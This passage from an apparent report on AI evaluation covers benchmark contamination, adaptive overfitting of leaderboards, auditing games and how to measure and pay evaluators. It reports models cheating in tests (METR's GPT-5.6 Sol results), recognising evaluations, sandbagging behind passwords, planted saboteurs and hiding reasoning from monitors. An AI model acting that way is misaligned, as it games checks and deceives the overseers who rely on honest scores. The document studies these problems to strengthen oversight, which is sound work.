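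The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining problems were too hard or faulty. It reviewed the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these, or about 82 of the test's 500 problems, had checks that rejected working solutions. If those checks rejected every honest solution, a perfect programmer would score only about 84%. A model that had seen the official solutions in training might score higher by reproducing details that the faulty checks require. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect memory rather than skill. The research organisation Epoch AI has also reviewed the test and rates it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

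Models can also find answers during a test. According to a background page by NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the evaluation company Scale AI caught models looking up test answers online. Their performance fell by about 15% when Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, which hosts many of the tests. Users of SWE-bench Verified also discovered models searching a project's records for later versions of the code. Evaluators can close these loopholes once they find them, but until then they will unknowingly report inflated scores.

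### Training on similar tasks

A developer can keep every test question out of the training data and still train the model on the same kind of problem. This can be legitimate, since a school may teach algebra because the exam includes it, and the pupils do learn algebra. The score becomes misleading when readers take it as evidence about things the test doesn't cover. Training of this kind is also harder to detect than contamination, because there are no copied questions to search for.

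Safety research can create this problem too. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how OpenAI and Apollo Research developed tests for scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. They found behaviour consistent with scheming in several companies' models and tried an early training method to reduce it. If the same partners develop both the tests and the training method, a better score might mean that the model schemes less, or that it has learned to recognise the tests.

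Tests from someone who had no part in training the model can help separate these explanations. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how the two companies ran their in-house tests on each other's public models in summer 2025. The tests included flattery, self-preservation, help with misuse and the ability to undermine oversight. Each company had presumably not trained its models on the other's private tests. But the two are competitors, and because the models were already public, the exercise could not prevent a bad release.

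### How scores leak information about a test

When an evaluator scores several versions of a model, the developer can use the scores to choose among them. In July 2026, Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page listed an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that compared it with pre-release versions. There is no sign that OpenAI chose a version by its Apollo results, but a company in this position could. Picking the version with the luckiest score causes the selective reporting that Singh and colleagues studied on Chatbot Arena. The error in the reported score can grow much faster if the developer also uses each score to decide what to try next, a practice statisticians call adaptive testing.

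Suppose first that the developer fixes k versions in advance, and the evaluator tests them all on the same n items. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard bound for this case. The chance that any of the k scores differs from the true value by more than ε is at most

2k · exp(−2ε²n)

For 100 versions and 10,000 items, this chance is 5% when ε is about 0.02, or two percentage points. With k versions and n items, the error scales as √((log k)/n), so it grows very slowly with the number of versions. Going from 100 versions to 10,000 only doubles log k.

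If the developer chooses each version after seeing the earlier scores, the error can grow as √(k/n). With 100 versions (k) and 10,000 test items (n), that is 0.10, ignoring constant factors, compared with 0.02 when the versions don't depend on earlier scores. Blum and Hardt demonstrate this with an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject. A participant submits many sets of random answers to the same yes-or-no questions, keeps those that scored above 50%, and takes the majority answer to each question. Each set kept matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages.

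The gap between combining random submissions and picking the luckiest one becomes serious when a developer asks for many scores. With 10,000 questions and 1,000 random submissions, the combined answers would score about 57% and the luckiest submission about 51.6%, though both would score 50% on new questions. With only 100 submissions, the scores would be about 52.2% and 51.3%. That difference is much smaller than the formulas' values of 0.10 and 0.02 suggest, because the formulas leave out the constants.

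Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, measure the same problem by the number of test items needed for a given accuracy. This number grows with log m for m questions fixed in advance, but in proportion to m when the questions depend on earlier answers and the evaluator answers with plain averages. A single round of adaptation is enough to cause this faster growth. Adding random noise to each answer reduces it to roughly √m. They also give a method for which the number of items grows with the number of rounds of feedback multiplied by log m. An evaluator who returns 100 scores in two batches can therefore reveal much less about the test than one who returns them one at a time.

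### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt propose a way to keep a public ranking accurate without limiting the number of submissions. Their method, the Ladder, compares each new submission with the participant's previous best. If the new one is better by more than a set margin, the organiser publishes its score, rounded to the nearest multiple of that margin. Otherwise, the organiser repeats the previous best score.

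This works because the participant learns very little from most submissions. With a margin of 0.05, a score between 0 and 1 can improve by that much only about 20 times, however many submissions they make. Relatively few feedback histories are therefore possible, which limits how closely anyone can fit the hidden answers. The table compares the Ladder's guaranteed error with the other two cases, for 10,000 items and ignoring constants.

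| Scores requested | Versions fixed in advance: √((log k)/n) | Each version chosen after the last score: √(k/n) | Ladder: ((log k)/n)^(1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The Ladder's guarantee is barely better at 100 requests, but it hardly worsens as requests increase. When Blum and Hardt simulated their attack on a test of 4,000 items, an ordinary ranking that reported scores to five decimal places became strongly biased, while the Ladder's bias stayed small.

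It is less clear how often people overfit this badly in practice. Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from 200 teams in a real competition on Kaggle, a platform for data science contests. The ranking hardly changed, because little overfitting had occurred. But Dwork and colleagues say Kaggle's final tests on unused data frequently reveal significant overfitting. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who check only whether their latest attempt clearly beats their best one already behave as if the organiser were using the Ladder. A small team that tests its model a few times is probably in this position, while an automated search that tries thousands of settings and keeps every small gain is closer to the attack.

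A participant with several accounts weakens the protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test items needed under the Ladder grows in proportion to the number of accounts. If Meta's 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena had each counted as a separate account on a test that used the Ladder, the organiser would have needed about 27 times as many items for the same accuracy. An evaluator should therefore apply the rule to a company as a whole, not to each model.

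*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a similar method called Thresholdout. The developer measures a result on its own training data, and the evaluator checks it against a hidden test. If the two roughly agree, the evaluator only confirms this, which gives the developer a single bit of information. If they disagree, the evaluator returns a number with random noise added. The evaluator can then answer a very large number of questions, provided the developer doesn't overfit too often.

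The amount of information matters because b bits of feedback allow at most 2^b different histories. In the example with 500 harmful requests, a pass or fail gives one bit. The number of compliances gives at most nine bits, because there are 501 possible counts. An engineer would most like to have a list of which 30 requests the model complied with, which gives about 160 bits.

A developer can pass a small test by luck, even if the evaluator reports only "pass" or "fail". If a developer submits ten models that each comply with 6% of requests, there is up to an 80% chance that at least one will pass. A test of 5,000 requests would reduce this chance to about 1%.

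### Models that satisfy the grader

A model can also exploit a test without help from its developer. In reinforcement learning, a model may be rewarded for using a loophole to get around a training task. NIST explains that models may learn such strategies in training and then use them in tests. It counts a solution as cheating if the evaluator did not intend it, whether or not the model understood that it was against the rules, because the score is misleading in both cases. Such solutions also make comparisons unfair, since a model that follows the spirit of the instructions will score lower.

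In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes in 50% of tries. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same standard setup. The model sometimes exploited faults in the test environment and sometimes used methods the task did not allow. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts to cheat.

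| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Each way of handling the cheating attempts has a weakness. Counting them as failures may underestimate the model, since it might have been able to solve the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for exploiting loopholes. Discarding them left METR without data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR considered none of the three figures robust. *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, an article by the news outlet Transformer, notes that the lowest figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is almost seven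 working weeks.

For a test of dangerous capability, a deployment team would prefer the 11.3-hour estimate. METR's usual rule happens to give that estimate, so an evaluator who wanted to please OpenAI could have reported it alone. METR made the honest choice and published all three estimates, though they differ by a factor of at least 24.

METR still concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones, and that it did not reach the Critical level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. An independent evaluator whose own test has failed may have to rely on the developer's numbers. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the post. METR said it had not changed its conclusions because of their review, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

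Evaluators can measure cheating directly by setting tasks that no one can solve honestly, so that any success must be a cheat. NIST describes how researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built impossible versions of common tests. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. If that pattern continues, the most capable models, which evaluators most need to understand, will be the hardest to measure.

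### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness causes a different error, because the model's answers in the test may be legitimate but unlike its answers elsewhere. Gasser and colleagues compare it to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers wrote software that detected an official test and changed how the car ran. They say there is now direct evidence that advanced models can recognize an evaluation and work out its purpose, and they argue that a model can adapt to test conditions without being told to.

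Suppose the model in the 500-request example recognises 60% of the requests as a test and refuses all of those, but complies with 6% of the rest. It will comply with about 12 of the 500, or 2.4%, and pass easily. In a test of dangerous capability, a model might instead do badly on purpose. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reports that researchers have made language models underperform on tests of dangerous abilities while still doing well on general ones. This shows that selective underperformance is possible, but not that any released model does it without being made to.

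METR observed substantial awareness of the test situation in GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasoned about the evaluation environment, but METR did not estimate how much this changed the results. To estimate the effect, researchers would need to change what the model believes about its situation while keeping the task the same. *Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face*, a post on the Alignment Forum, proposes experiments of this kind. Researchers would train a copy of the model on invented documents so that it believes one action will please the grader and another will get it deployed. Its choice would show which of the two has more influence on its behaviour. The post proposes using a method from OpenAI and Apollo to measure how far the model seeks reward for its own sake. The invented documents might themselves change the model's behaviour, so researchers would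 need to compare the results carefully with those from copies not trained on the documents.

GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour included cheating and concealment. METR finds it reassuring that OpenAI detected and reported these faults, because OpenAI would probably have detected more serious ones too. If a future model showed far fewer faults, METR could become more worried, since the model might have learned to evade detection. This reasoning is plausible, but it makes a good result hard to interpret, because a model that behaves well may be safer or may only be better at hiding its faults. METR says that a conventional test before release cannot distinguish between the two. To do so, evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

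### Two formal treatments

Two mathematical papers from 2026 examine how far better evaluation could reduce these problems. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues treat the developer as the strategic party. They assume that society cares about a finite set of tasks, weighted by importance. The evaluator knows only some of these tasks, and the developer knows a different and possibly larger set. The evaluator announces how it will score the model, and the developer then trains the model to maximize its expected score.

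There is a proof that if the evaluator publishes a fixed test that leaves out some tasks, there are always possible circumstances in which the developer will not build the best model for society. Drawing tasks at random from a private set can help. Suppose there are 100 important tasks, of which the evaluator can test 60 and the developer knows 90. If the evaluator publishes its 60 tasks, the developer trains for those. If the evaluator keeps them private and the developer thinks any of the 90 might come up, it has reason to train for all 90. The evaluator then benefits from the developer's knowledge of tasks that the evaluator can't test.

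The advantage depends on the developer overestimating the evaluator. It also fades as the developer sees more tasks. In one version of the model, the loss to society after the evaluator has revealed m tasks is at most

4B · m/(m + |F|)

where |F| is the total number of tasks and B is the largest possible difference in a score. Using fewer tasks per round slows the leak but makes the scores noisier. An evaluator who goes from four tasks per round to 16 halves the random error and reveals tasks four times as fast.

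The evaluator can recover by finding and filling gaps in its test, for example after users report harm. Truong and colleagues simulated this using real test data from 48 AI systems, with an evaluator who knew about only four of eight relevant skills. The loss to society kept growing if the evaluator didn't correct its test, but rose at first and then fell if it did. However, the developers were simulated too, and the theory depends on what a developer believes, which is hard to measure. Finding gaps and adding tasks can also be slow. HELM, a well-known collection of tests, added only about 20 in five years.

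Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of divided effort to the model itself. They assume that good work has several dimensions, that the evaluation covers only some of them, that the model responds to the evaluation, and that it has limited resources. Its behaviour depends on a mixture of the score and the developer's true goals, in which λ is the share of the score. A dimension with true importance w and reward weight r then has this effective weight:

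λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation covers it

(1 − λ)w if it does not

Under the usual assumption of diminishing returns, the model will provably put too little effort into the dimensions the evaluation leaves out. Suppose a coding model has 100 units of effort to divide between making a program work and making it secure. Both matter equally, and the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it, so the best division is 50–50. If the evaluation checks only whether the program works, and the model therefore gives security half as much weight, it will spend 80 units on making the program work and 20 on security. Total quality falls by about 5%, but security falls by 37%.

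A fifth assumption concerns models that can use tools. Each pair of tools may interact in ways that need checking, so the number of dimensions to evaluate grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If half of all pairs interact and the evaluators can cover one dimension per tool, they cover 50% of the dimensions with five tools, 17% with 20 and 4% with 100. Wang and Huang prove that coverage approaches zero as tools are added unless the evaluation budget grows as fast as the square of their number.

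The proof shows that some distortion is inevitable under these assumptions, but it could be tiny if λ is small or if effort on a measured dimension also improves an unmeasured one. Wang and Huang ran no experiments. They conjecture, without proof, that above some level of ability a model may start making its work harder to evaluate instead of merely neglecting what nobody checks. An independent evaluator with the same incomplete test would face the same distortion, since the proof does not depend on who employs the evaluator.

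### Keeping tests secret while developers learn

Held-out tests are the simplest defence against contamination, and also hiding the results prevents a developer from choosing versions by score. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find faults in the test. People outside the original team could inspect the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which allowed OpenAI to show that it had bad checks and users to find models searching through later code. An evaluator with a secret test needs someone else to review it in confidence, or the test's errors may last for years.

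Evaluators can also replace test items regularly. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its time-horizon suite from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15. It also updated 53 others and more than doubled the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or longer. The added tasks came from an existing collection and had passed quality checks, so a large update does not always require writing new tasks. But old and new scores are not directly comparable unless the evaluator retests earlier models, which takes more time and computing power. Gasser and colleagues suggest giving every major evaluation framework an expiry date, after which it becomes invalid unless someone confirms that it still measures what it should.

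A developer can train on a type of test even if evaluators keep writing new questions of that type. To prevent this, evaluators need hidden test families, meaning whole kinds of tests the developer does not know about. If earlier tests used single requests in English, a hidden family might use long conversations, other languages or tasks with tools. But the developer then cannot know in advance what it must achieve, and may reasonably object if an unfamiliar test blocks a launch. Evaluators could publish the risks they will cover and the release threshold, but keep the form of the tests secret.

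A related safeguard is to keep training signals separate from monitoring signals. METR praises OpenAI for not training its models against their chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before answering. If a developer penalises suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to hide its intentions instead of changing them, which would deprive monitors of evidence. Engineers who see the model planning to cheat must therefore forgo the most direct way to stop it and instead find and fix the cause, such as a training task that rewarded cheating. Selecting between models can also weaken the separation. A company that trains 16 versions and keeps the one with the least suspicious reasoning has used the monitor to choose the model. This puts some pressure on the model, though much less than training on thousands of examples would.

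All these safeguards make it harder for developers to learn from a failure. An engineer who hears only that a model failed may spend weeks working on the wrong fault. But if the engineer receives all 30 failed requests, the fix may cover little beyond those requests. The evaluators could describe the type of failure without sharing the examples, for instance by reporting that the model complies too often late in a long conversation. The developer would then have to write its own examples, which would make a fix more likely to work beyond the test.

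Another option is to divide a large pool of requests at random. The developer might get an open set of 500 requests with full results, while the evaluators keep 5,000 hidden ones for the release decision and report only a pass or fail to the developer. If the model complied with 2% of the open requests and 6% of the hidden ones, the evaluators would know that it had adapted to the open set. They could give both rates to the board without telling the engineers which hidden requests the model had complied with. But the pool would have to be much larger than the test it replaces. Both sets would also come from the same pool, so a model that recognised this style of request as a test could still pass both.

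## How should evaluators themselves be measured and paid?

A company can keep its tests secret and give its evaluators a separate manager without knowing whether the evaluators are good at finding dangerous flaws. New laws mostly address this through credentials. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets organisations earn a state designation by demonstrating "expertise, independence, and documented methods". These are sensible entry requirements, but the auditors in Gujarat also needed degrees and certificates, yet failed to report most violations. The alternative is to judge evaluators by their results, although they may then game the measure as a deployment team might game a safety test.

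### Obvious targets and how evaluators could game them

If a company pays evaluators for each flaw they find, they can report one weakness in ten wordings as ten flaws, or report flaws that don't exist. Auditors may report nonexistent flaws even without a bonus. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tested an AI auditor by showing it 50 answers from a model and asking it to describe the model's hidden quirk or conclude that there was none. When the model was an ordinary Llama with no added quirk, the auditor correctly answered "none" in only 8% of trials, though it did so about half the time under two other prompts. Its usual false finding was a vague goal of maximising user engagement, which one could attribute to most models.

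Judging evaluators by how many releases they block gives them a reason to block safe models. It also penalises them for working with a careful deployment team, which fixes its models' flaws early and leaves little to block. Evaluators can easily meet a target for fast sign-off by trying each harmful request once instead of rewording it 20 times. The deployment team's satisfaction is an even worse target, because the team will usually prefer evaluators who pass its models quickly. The team could still give useful feedback on whether the evaluators' reports were clear and whether its engineers could reproduce the flaws.

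The number of incidents after release is the measure closest to what the public cares about, but it also depends on who uses the model and how closely the company monitors it, and evaluators can keep it low by blocking nearly everything. Serious incidents are also too rare to judge one team by. If each release has a 2% chance of a serious incident with a careful team and a 4% chance with a careless one, 82% of careful teams and 66% of careless ones would have had no serious incidents after ten releases. It would take roughly 1,000 releases from each team to tell them apart reliably.

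### Seeded faults

A company can measure evaluators' detection rate directly by planting known flaws. Suppose a separate team prepares 20 copies of a model, each with a different dangerous behaviour, and the evaluators find 14. Their detection rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 85%. A team that finds only half of such flaws in the long run would still find 14 or more out of 20 about 6% of the time. If the evaluators found 70 out of 100, the interval would narrow to between 60% and 78%.

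Evaluators could find all 20 by flagging every model they see, so the set must also include clean copies. The share of clean copies they flag is their false alarm rate. Suppose 10 of every 100 real models have a serious flaw, and the evaluators have a detection rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 20%. They will flag 7 of the flawed models and 18 of the 90 sound ones, so only 28% of their warnings will be right. Executives who notice this may start to ignore the warnings.

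### What auditing games have found

Researchers call such an exercise an auditing game. Marks and colleagues ran the best-known one in 2025. They trained a model to please the reward models that score answers during training, and to keep this objective secret. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the objective. Skilled people can therefore find a hidden objective, but with only four teams, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 30% to 95%.

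Collecting more data from people is hard. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* explains that human auditors can't replay a game once they know the answer, and that recruiting enough experts for meaningful statistics is close to impossible. Anthropic therefore had AI agents play the same game many times. A single agent won 13% of the time under realistic conditions, partly because it fixated on its early ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agents, so they might do worse on a new one.

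AuditBench has more variety, with 56 models and 14 planted behaviours. One model invents citations about AI safety, and another subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained the models not to confess. Their investigator, an agent built on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, had 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which used a second model to write varied openings for the target model to continue.

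Some tools that produced useful evidence by themselves did not help the agent. In two-thirds of the runs that offered a simpler version of the text-completion tool, the agent never used it. One tool that was supposed to make models more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3%, because models admitted to faults they did not have and the agent followed false leads. A company should therefore test its evaluators with the tools and time they would have in a real assessment, since evaluators with good tools may still use them poorly.

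The scoring in AuditBench would also be a poor basis for pay. The agent could submit ten guesses and succeeded if any one was right. This is a reasonable way to compare tools, but it let the agent make nine wrong guesses without penalty.

The UK's AI Security Institute and its partners did count false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game with five models. Three were honest, and two deliberately performed badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The team that prepared the models could also give them odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to confuse the evaluators. With 160 person-hours, the evaluators classified only one model correctly, missing one of the two underperformers and flagging all three honest models. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly,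 still below the average of 2.5 they could expect from guessing at random.

If a company had scored these evaluators only on flaws found, they would have scored a respectable 50% on their first attempt. But their false alarm rate was 100%, which shows that they could not tell the two kinds of model apart. Taylor and colleagues give no general detection rate because they had only one evaluation team and ten models, including those from a trial game.

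Anthropic has tested a version of its own pre-release audit in a similar way. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two benign models. The auditor, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, identified all five correctly within two hours. He put the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. The saboteurs made no effort to hide, so this tested a basic case, and catching three out of three still leaves a confidence interval of 44% to 100% for the detection rate.

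In the same exercise, Anthropic's automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts and almost always flagged the sabotage when it scored them individually. But its summary report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because many milder faults obscured the evidence of the others. The auditor found the other two by reading the worst transcripts himself. An evaluation team could also use seeded faults to learn whether it fails to produce the evidence or produces it and then overlooks it.

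### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

Researchers usually plant a behaviour by training a finished model on many examples of it, or on invented documents that describe it. This can leave traces that a natural flaw would not. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the internal activity of 33 such models before and after the training. Even on unrelated text, the difference often revealed what the training had been about. An AI agent that could see these differences was over 30 times better at identifying specific details than agents that could only chat with the models. Adding unrelated text to the training removed most of the traces, but Minder and colleagues could not rule out other problems.

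*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) tested how much the method of planting a quirk in a model affects how easily the quirk can be found. The researchers used seven methods to give small models three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food and a fixation on submarines. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but tools that read the models' internal activity still found it much more easily in some models than in others. Quirks acquired during a stage of a model's ordinary training, which is more realistic, were often among the hardest to find. When the researchers passed a quirk on by training a second model on the first one's answers, one tool's average success fell from 41.1% to 16.3%.

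AuditBench shows a similar effect with larger models and more worrying behaviours. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the training method that produced the easiest targets and 22.2% for the one that produced the hardest. A detection rate therefore depends partly on how the faults were planted. If one evaluation firm finds 70% of its seeded faults and another finds 50% of a different set, the first may simply have had easier faults to find.

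Natural flaws may be easier or harder to find than planted ones. Taylor and colleagues point out that they trained their models directly to underperform, so the models had no need to reason about it in writing. A model that underperforms without such training might reveal its plan in its written reasoning, or it might be better at avoiding detection. Companies should therefore plant faults in several ways and report a detection rate for each.

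### How many flaws do two teams miss?

A company can also measure evaluators using natural flaws, if two teams search the same model without communicating. Suppose the first team finds 30 flaws, the second finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The second team has found 18 of the first team's 30, or 60%. If it finds 60% of all flaws, its own 24 must be about 60% of the total:

total ≈ (30 × 24)/18 = 40

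Together the teams know of 30 + 24 − 18 = 36, so about four remain undiscovered. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. The first team found 18 of the second team's 24, a detection rate of 75%.

Chance alone leaves a margin of error of about five flaws. The larger problem is that the method assumes the second team is equally likely to find flaws the first team found and flaws the first team missed. Two teams with similar training and tools will usually find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones. Suppose a model has 30 easy flaws, of which each team finds 80%, and 30 hard ones, of which each team finds 10%. Each team will find 27 flaws on average, with between 19 and 20 in common. The formula then gives a total of about 37, which implies that the teams have missed three flaws when they have actually missed about 25.

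Shared blind spots therefore make the estimate too low, so the safest reading of "four undiscovered" is "at least four". The estimate is too high if the teams divide up the work, with one testing English and the other testing everything else, because they then find few flaws in common. Somebody also has to decide when two reports describe the same flaw. If a strict judge accepts only 15 matches instead of 18, the estimated total rises from 40 to 48. An independent judge should make these decisions before anyone calculates the total.

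### Scoring evaluators' forecasts

Evaluators often have to say how likely something is, and a company can check their probabilities against what happens. The Brier score, named after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an evaluator truly believes that an event has probability q, the score they expect from stating p is

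q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on what the evaluator reports. The first term reaches its minimum of zero when p = q, so an evaluator does best by reporting their true belief. Suppose they think there is a 30% chance that a second team will measure a compliance rate above 5%. Their expected score is 0.21 if they report 30%, 0.25 if they report 10% to please the deployment team, and 0.30 if they report 0%.

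Other rules that look fair can reward exaggeration. If the company used the absolute difference between p and the outcome, where lower is better, the same evaluator would expect a score of 0.42 by honestly saying 30% but 0.30 by saying 0%, so evaluators would learn to sound more certain than they are.

The auditor in Treutlein and colleagues' exercise would do well under the Brier rule. His probabilities imply an average score of about 0.10 or lower, compared with 0.25 for someone who answered 50% for every model.

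However, the Brier rule gives only a weak incentive against small distortions. If the company pays a bonus of $10,000 × (1 − score), an evaluator who believes the probability is 30% but reports 10% loses $400 on average, and the deployment team could easily offer a favour worth more than that. Proper scoring therefore complements separation but can't replace it.

Evaluators should also forecast events whose outcomes will soon be known. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) breaks down the risk from a model that covertly pursues its own aims into three probabilities: that the model is able to scheme, that it will scheme if it is able, and that this leads to an unacceptable outcome. If an evaluator puts them at 40%, 5% and 10%, the overall risk is 0.2%. Balesni and colleagues warn that current methods for producing such numbers would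 very likely be miscalibrated. Scoring the estimates against outcomes would take far too long to correct this, because an event with a true probability of 0.2% and one with a true probability of 1% would both usually fail to happen. An evaluator could instead forecast whether an outside team will get past the model's safeguards within 90 days, or whether a fresh test will confirm the first result.

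### Back-checks of a random sample

The reform that worked in Gujarat included random back-checks and pay for matching them. For AI, a second team could re-score a random sample of the model's answers without seeing the original scores. Suppose the evaluators of the model in the 5% example counted eight half-answers as refusals, and so recorded 22 compliances out of 500 instead of 30. The second team would have a 57% chance of seeing at least one of the eight if it re-scored 50 answers, and a 94% chance if it re-scored 150.

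The second team could also put fresh requests to the same model. A single comparison is rarely conclusive. If the evaluators report 4% and the second team measures 6%, each on 500 requests, the gap of two percentage points is only about 1.5 times its standard error. But honest errors should go in both directions and average out over time. If the evaluators' results were two points lower on average across nine releases, the gap would be more than four times its standard error. A company should therefore track the average signed difference, which distinguishes lenient evaluators from merely inaccurate ones.

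### Problems that no scorecard solves

These measures cover ordinary flaws much better than severe events. An evaluator could find 90% of seeded faults and still miss the one flaw that leads to a catastrophe, and the company would have no earlier catastrophe to learn from. Annual audits will also produce data slowly. Illinois will require them for large AI developers from 2028, according to Kalkar and colleagues. At one audit per client each year, a firm with five clients would have only 25 assessments after five years.

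Blocked releases also make evaluators hard to measure, because nobody finds out whether a blocked model would have caused harm. Evaluators judged only on released models can protect their record by blocking every doubtful model. The company could ask a second team to keep testing blocked models, or let a few trusted users try them under close monitoring. This might show whether the flaw the evaluators reported was real, but not how much damage a full release would have done.

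Evaluators can also learn to recognise seeded faults, much as a model can learn to recognise a test. An evaluator who knows what traces seeding leaves could pick out the altered model without understanding its flaw. If 5 of the 14 successes came this way, the evaluators found only 9 of the other 15 faults, or 60%. Evaluators may also search harder if they suspect the company is testing them.

One defence is to give clean copies some training of the same kind, so that evaluators can't identify the altered models just by finding traces of training. In Anthropic's exercise, one of the two benign models and one of the saboteurs had been trained on invented documents. The company should also mix seeded faults into evaluators' ordinary work without announcing them, and reserve some planting methods for later years. It needs a secure record of which models contain seeded faults, because a planted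 saboteur would be dangerous if it reached customers.

### Pay

The safest base pay for evaluators is a fixed fee that does not depend on their verdict or how fast they reach it. A smaller bonus can reward accuracy, measured by back-checks, seeded faults and forecasts. The bonus should be as easy to earn by correctly clearing a safe model as by correctly failing a dangerous one.

Evaluators should not own shares or options in the company they assess. In the earlier example, reporting a flaw cost the shareholding evaluator $20,000, and an accuracy bonus of a few thousand dollars would not make up for that. The company could instead pay internal evaluators in cash or in shares of a broad investment fund. This pay would have to be generous, because engineers at a fast-growing AI company can earn a large part of their income from shares, and a safety role that pays much less will attract fewer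 good people.

Deferred pay can discourage concealment. Suppose the company holds back $40,000 of an evaluator's pay for three years, and the evaluator loses it if someone discovers they hid a flaw. With a 23.5% chance of discovery, this adds $9,400 to the expected cost of concealment. But the evaluator should lose the money only for hiding evidence or ignoring the agreed method. If any later incident cost them $40,000, they would have a strong reason to block every release, since a blocked model cannot cause an incident. There appears to be no study of deferred pay for AI evaluators, so this argument is theoretical.

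In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues also propose rules for outside auditors that would support such a system. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties, and people moving between auditing and the AI industry would have to wait before starting the new job. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop for a favourable auditor. However, waiting periods would reduce the number of available experts in a field that already has few, and long ones might drive some of the best people out of auditing.

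Someone independent must also run the checks on evaluators, because a deployment team that chose the seeded faults could make a strict evaluator look incompetent. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. It would be modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. It could also keep the records of seeded faults and choose which assessments to repeat. Inside a company, the internal audit team could do this.

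### Thresholds and analysis plans

Evaluators need authority over how they measure. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should be able to define metrics and criteria instead of only validating the company's choices. Companies should have a chance to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. Kalkar and colleagues add that evaluators should issue their findings, favourable or not, and that each finding should apply only to the version and uses the evaluators assessed.

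This authority can be misused too, so evaluators should commit to a method before they see any results. In the 5% example, the model fails if half-answers count as compliance and passes if they don't. An analysis plan would settle this in advance, along with how to treat faulty requests, how many times to run the test and what would justify another attempt. The evaluators should lodge a dated copy of the plan with the board or an outside body. They may depart from it if something unexpected happens, but they should report the results from both the planned and revised methods and explain the change.

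The plan must also specify how confident the company wants to be that the true rate is below 5%. It could require 95% confidence instead of just a measured rate below 5%, which would allow at most 16 compliances out of 500. The table compares the two rules for the 6% model and for one whose true rate is 4%.

| Rule | Most compliances allowed | Chance that the 6% model passes | Chance that the 4% model passes |
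|---|---|---|---|
| Measured rate below 5%, 500 requests | 24 | 15% | 85% |
| 95% confidence, 500 requests | 16 | 0.3% | 22% |
| 95% confidence, 5,000 requests | 224 | Almost zero | 96% |

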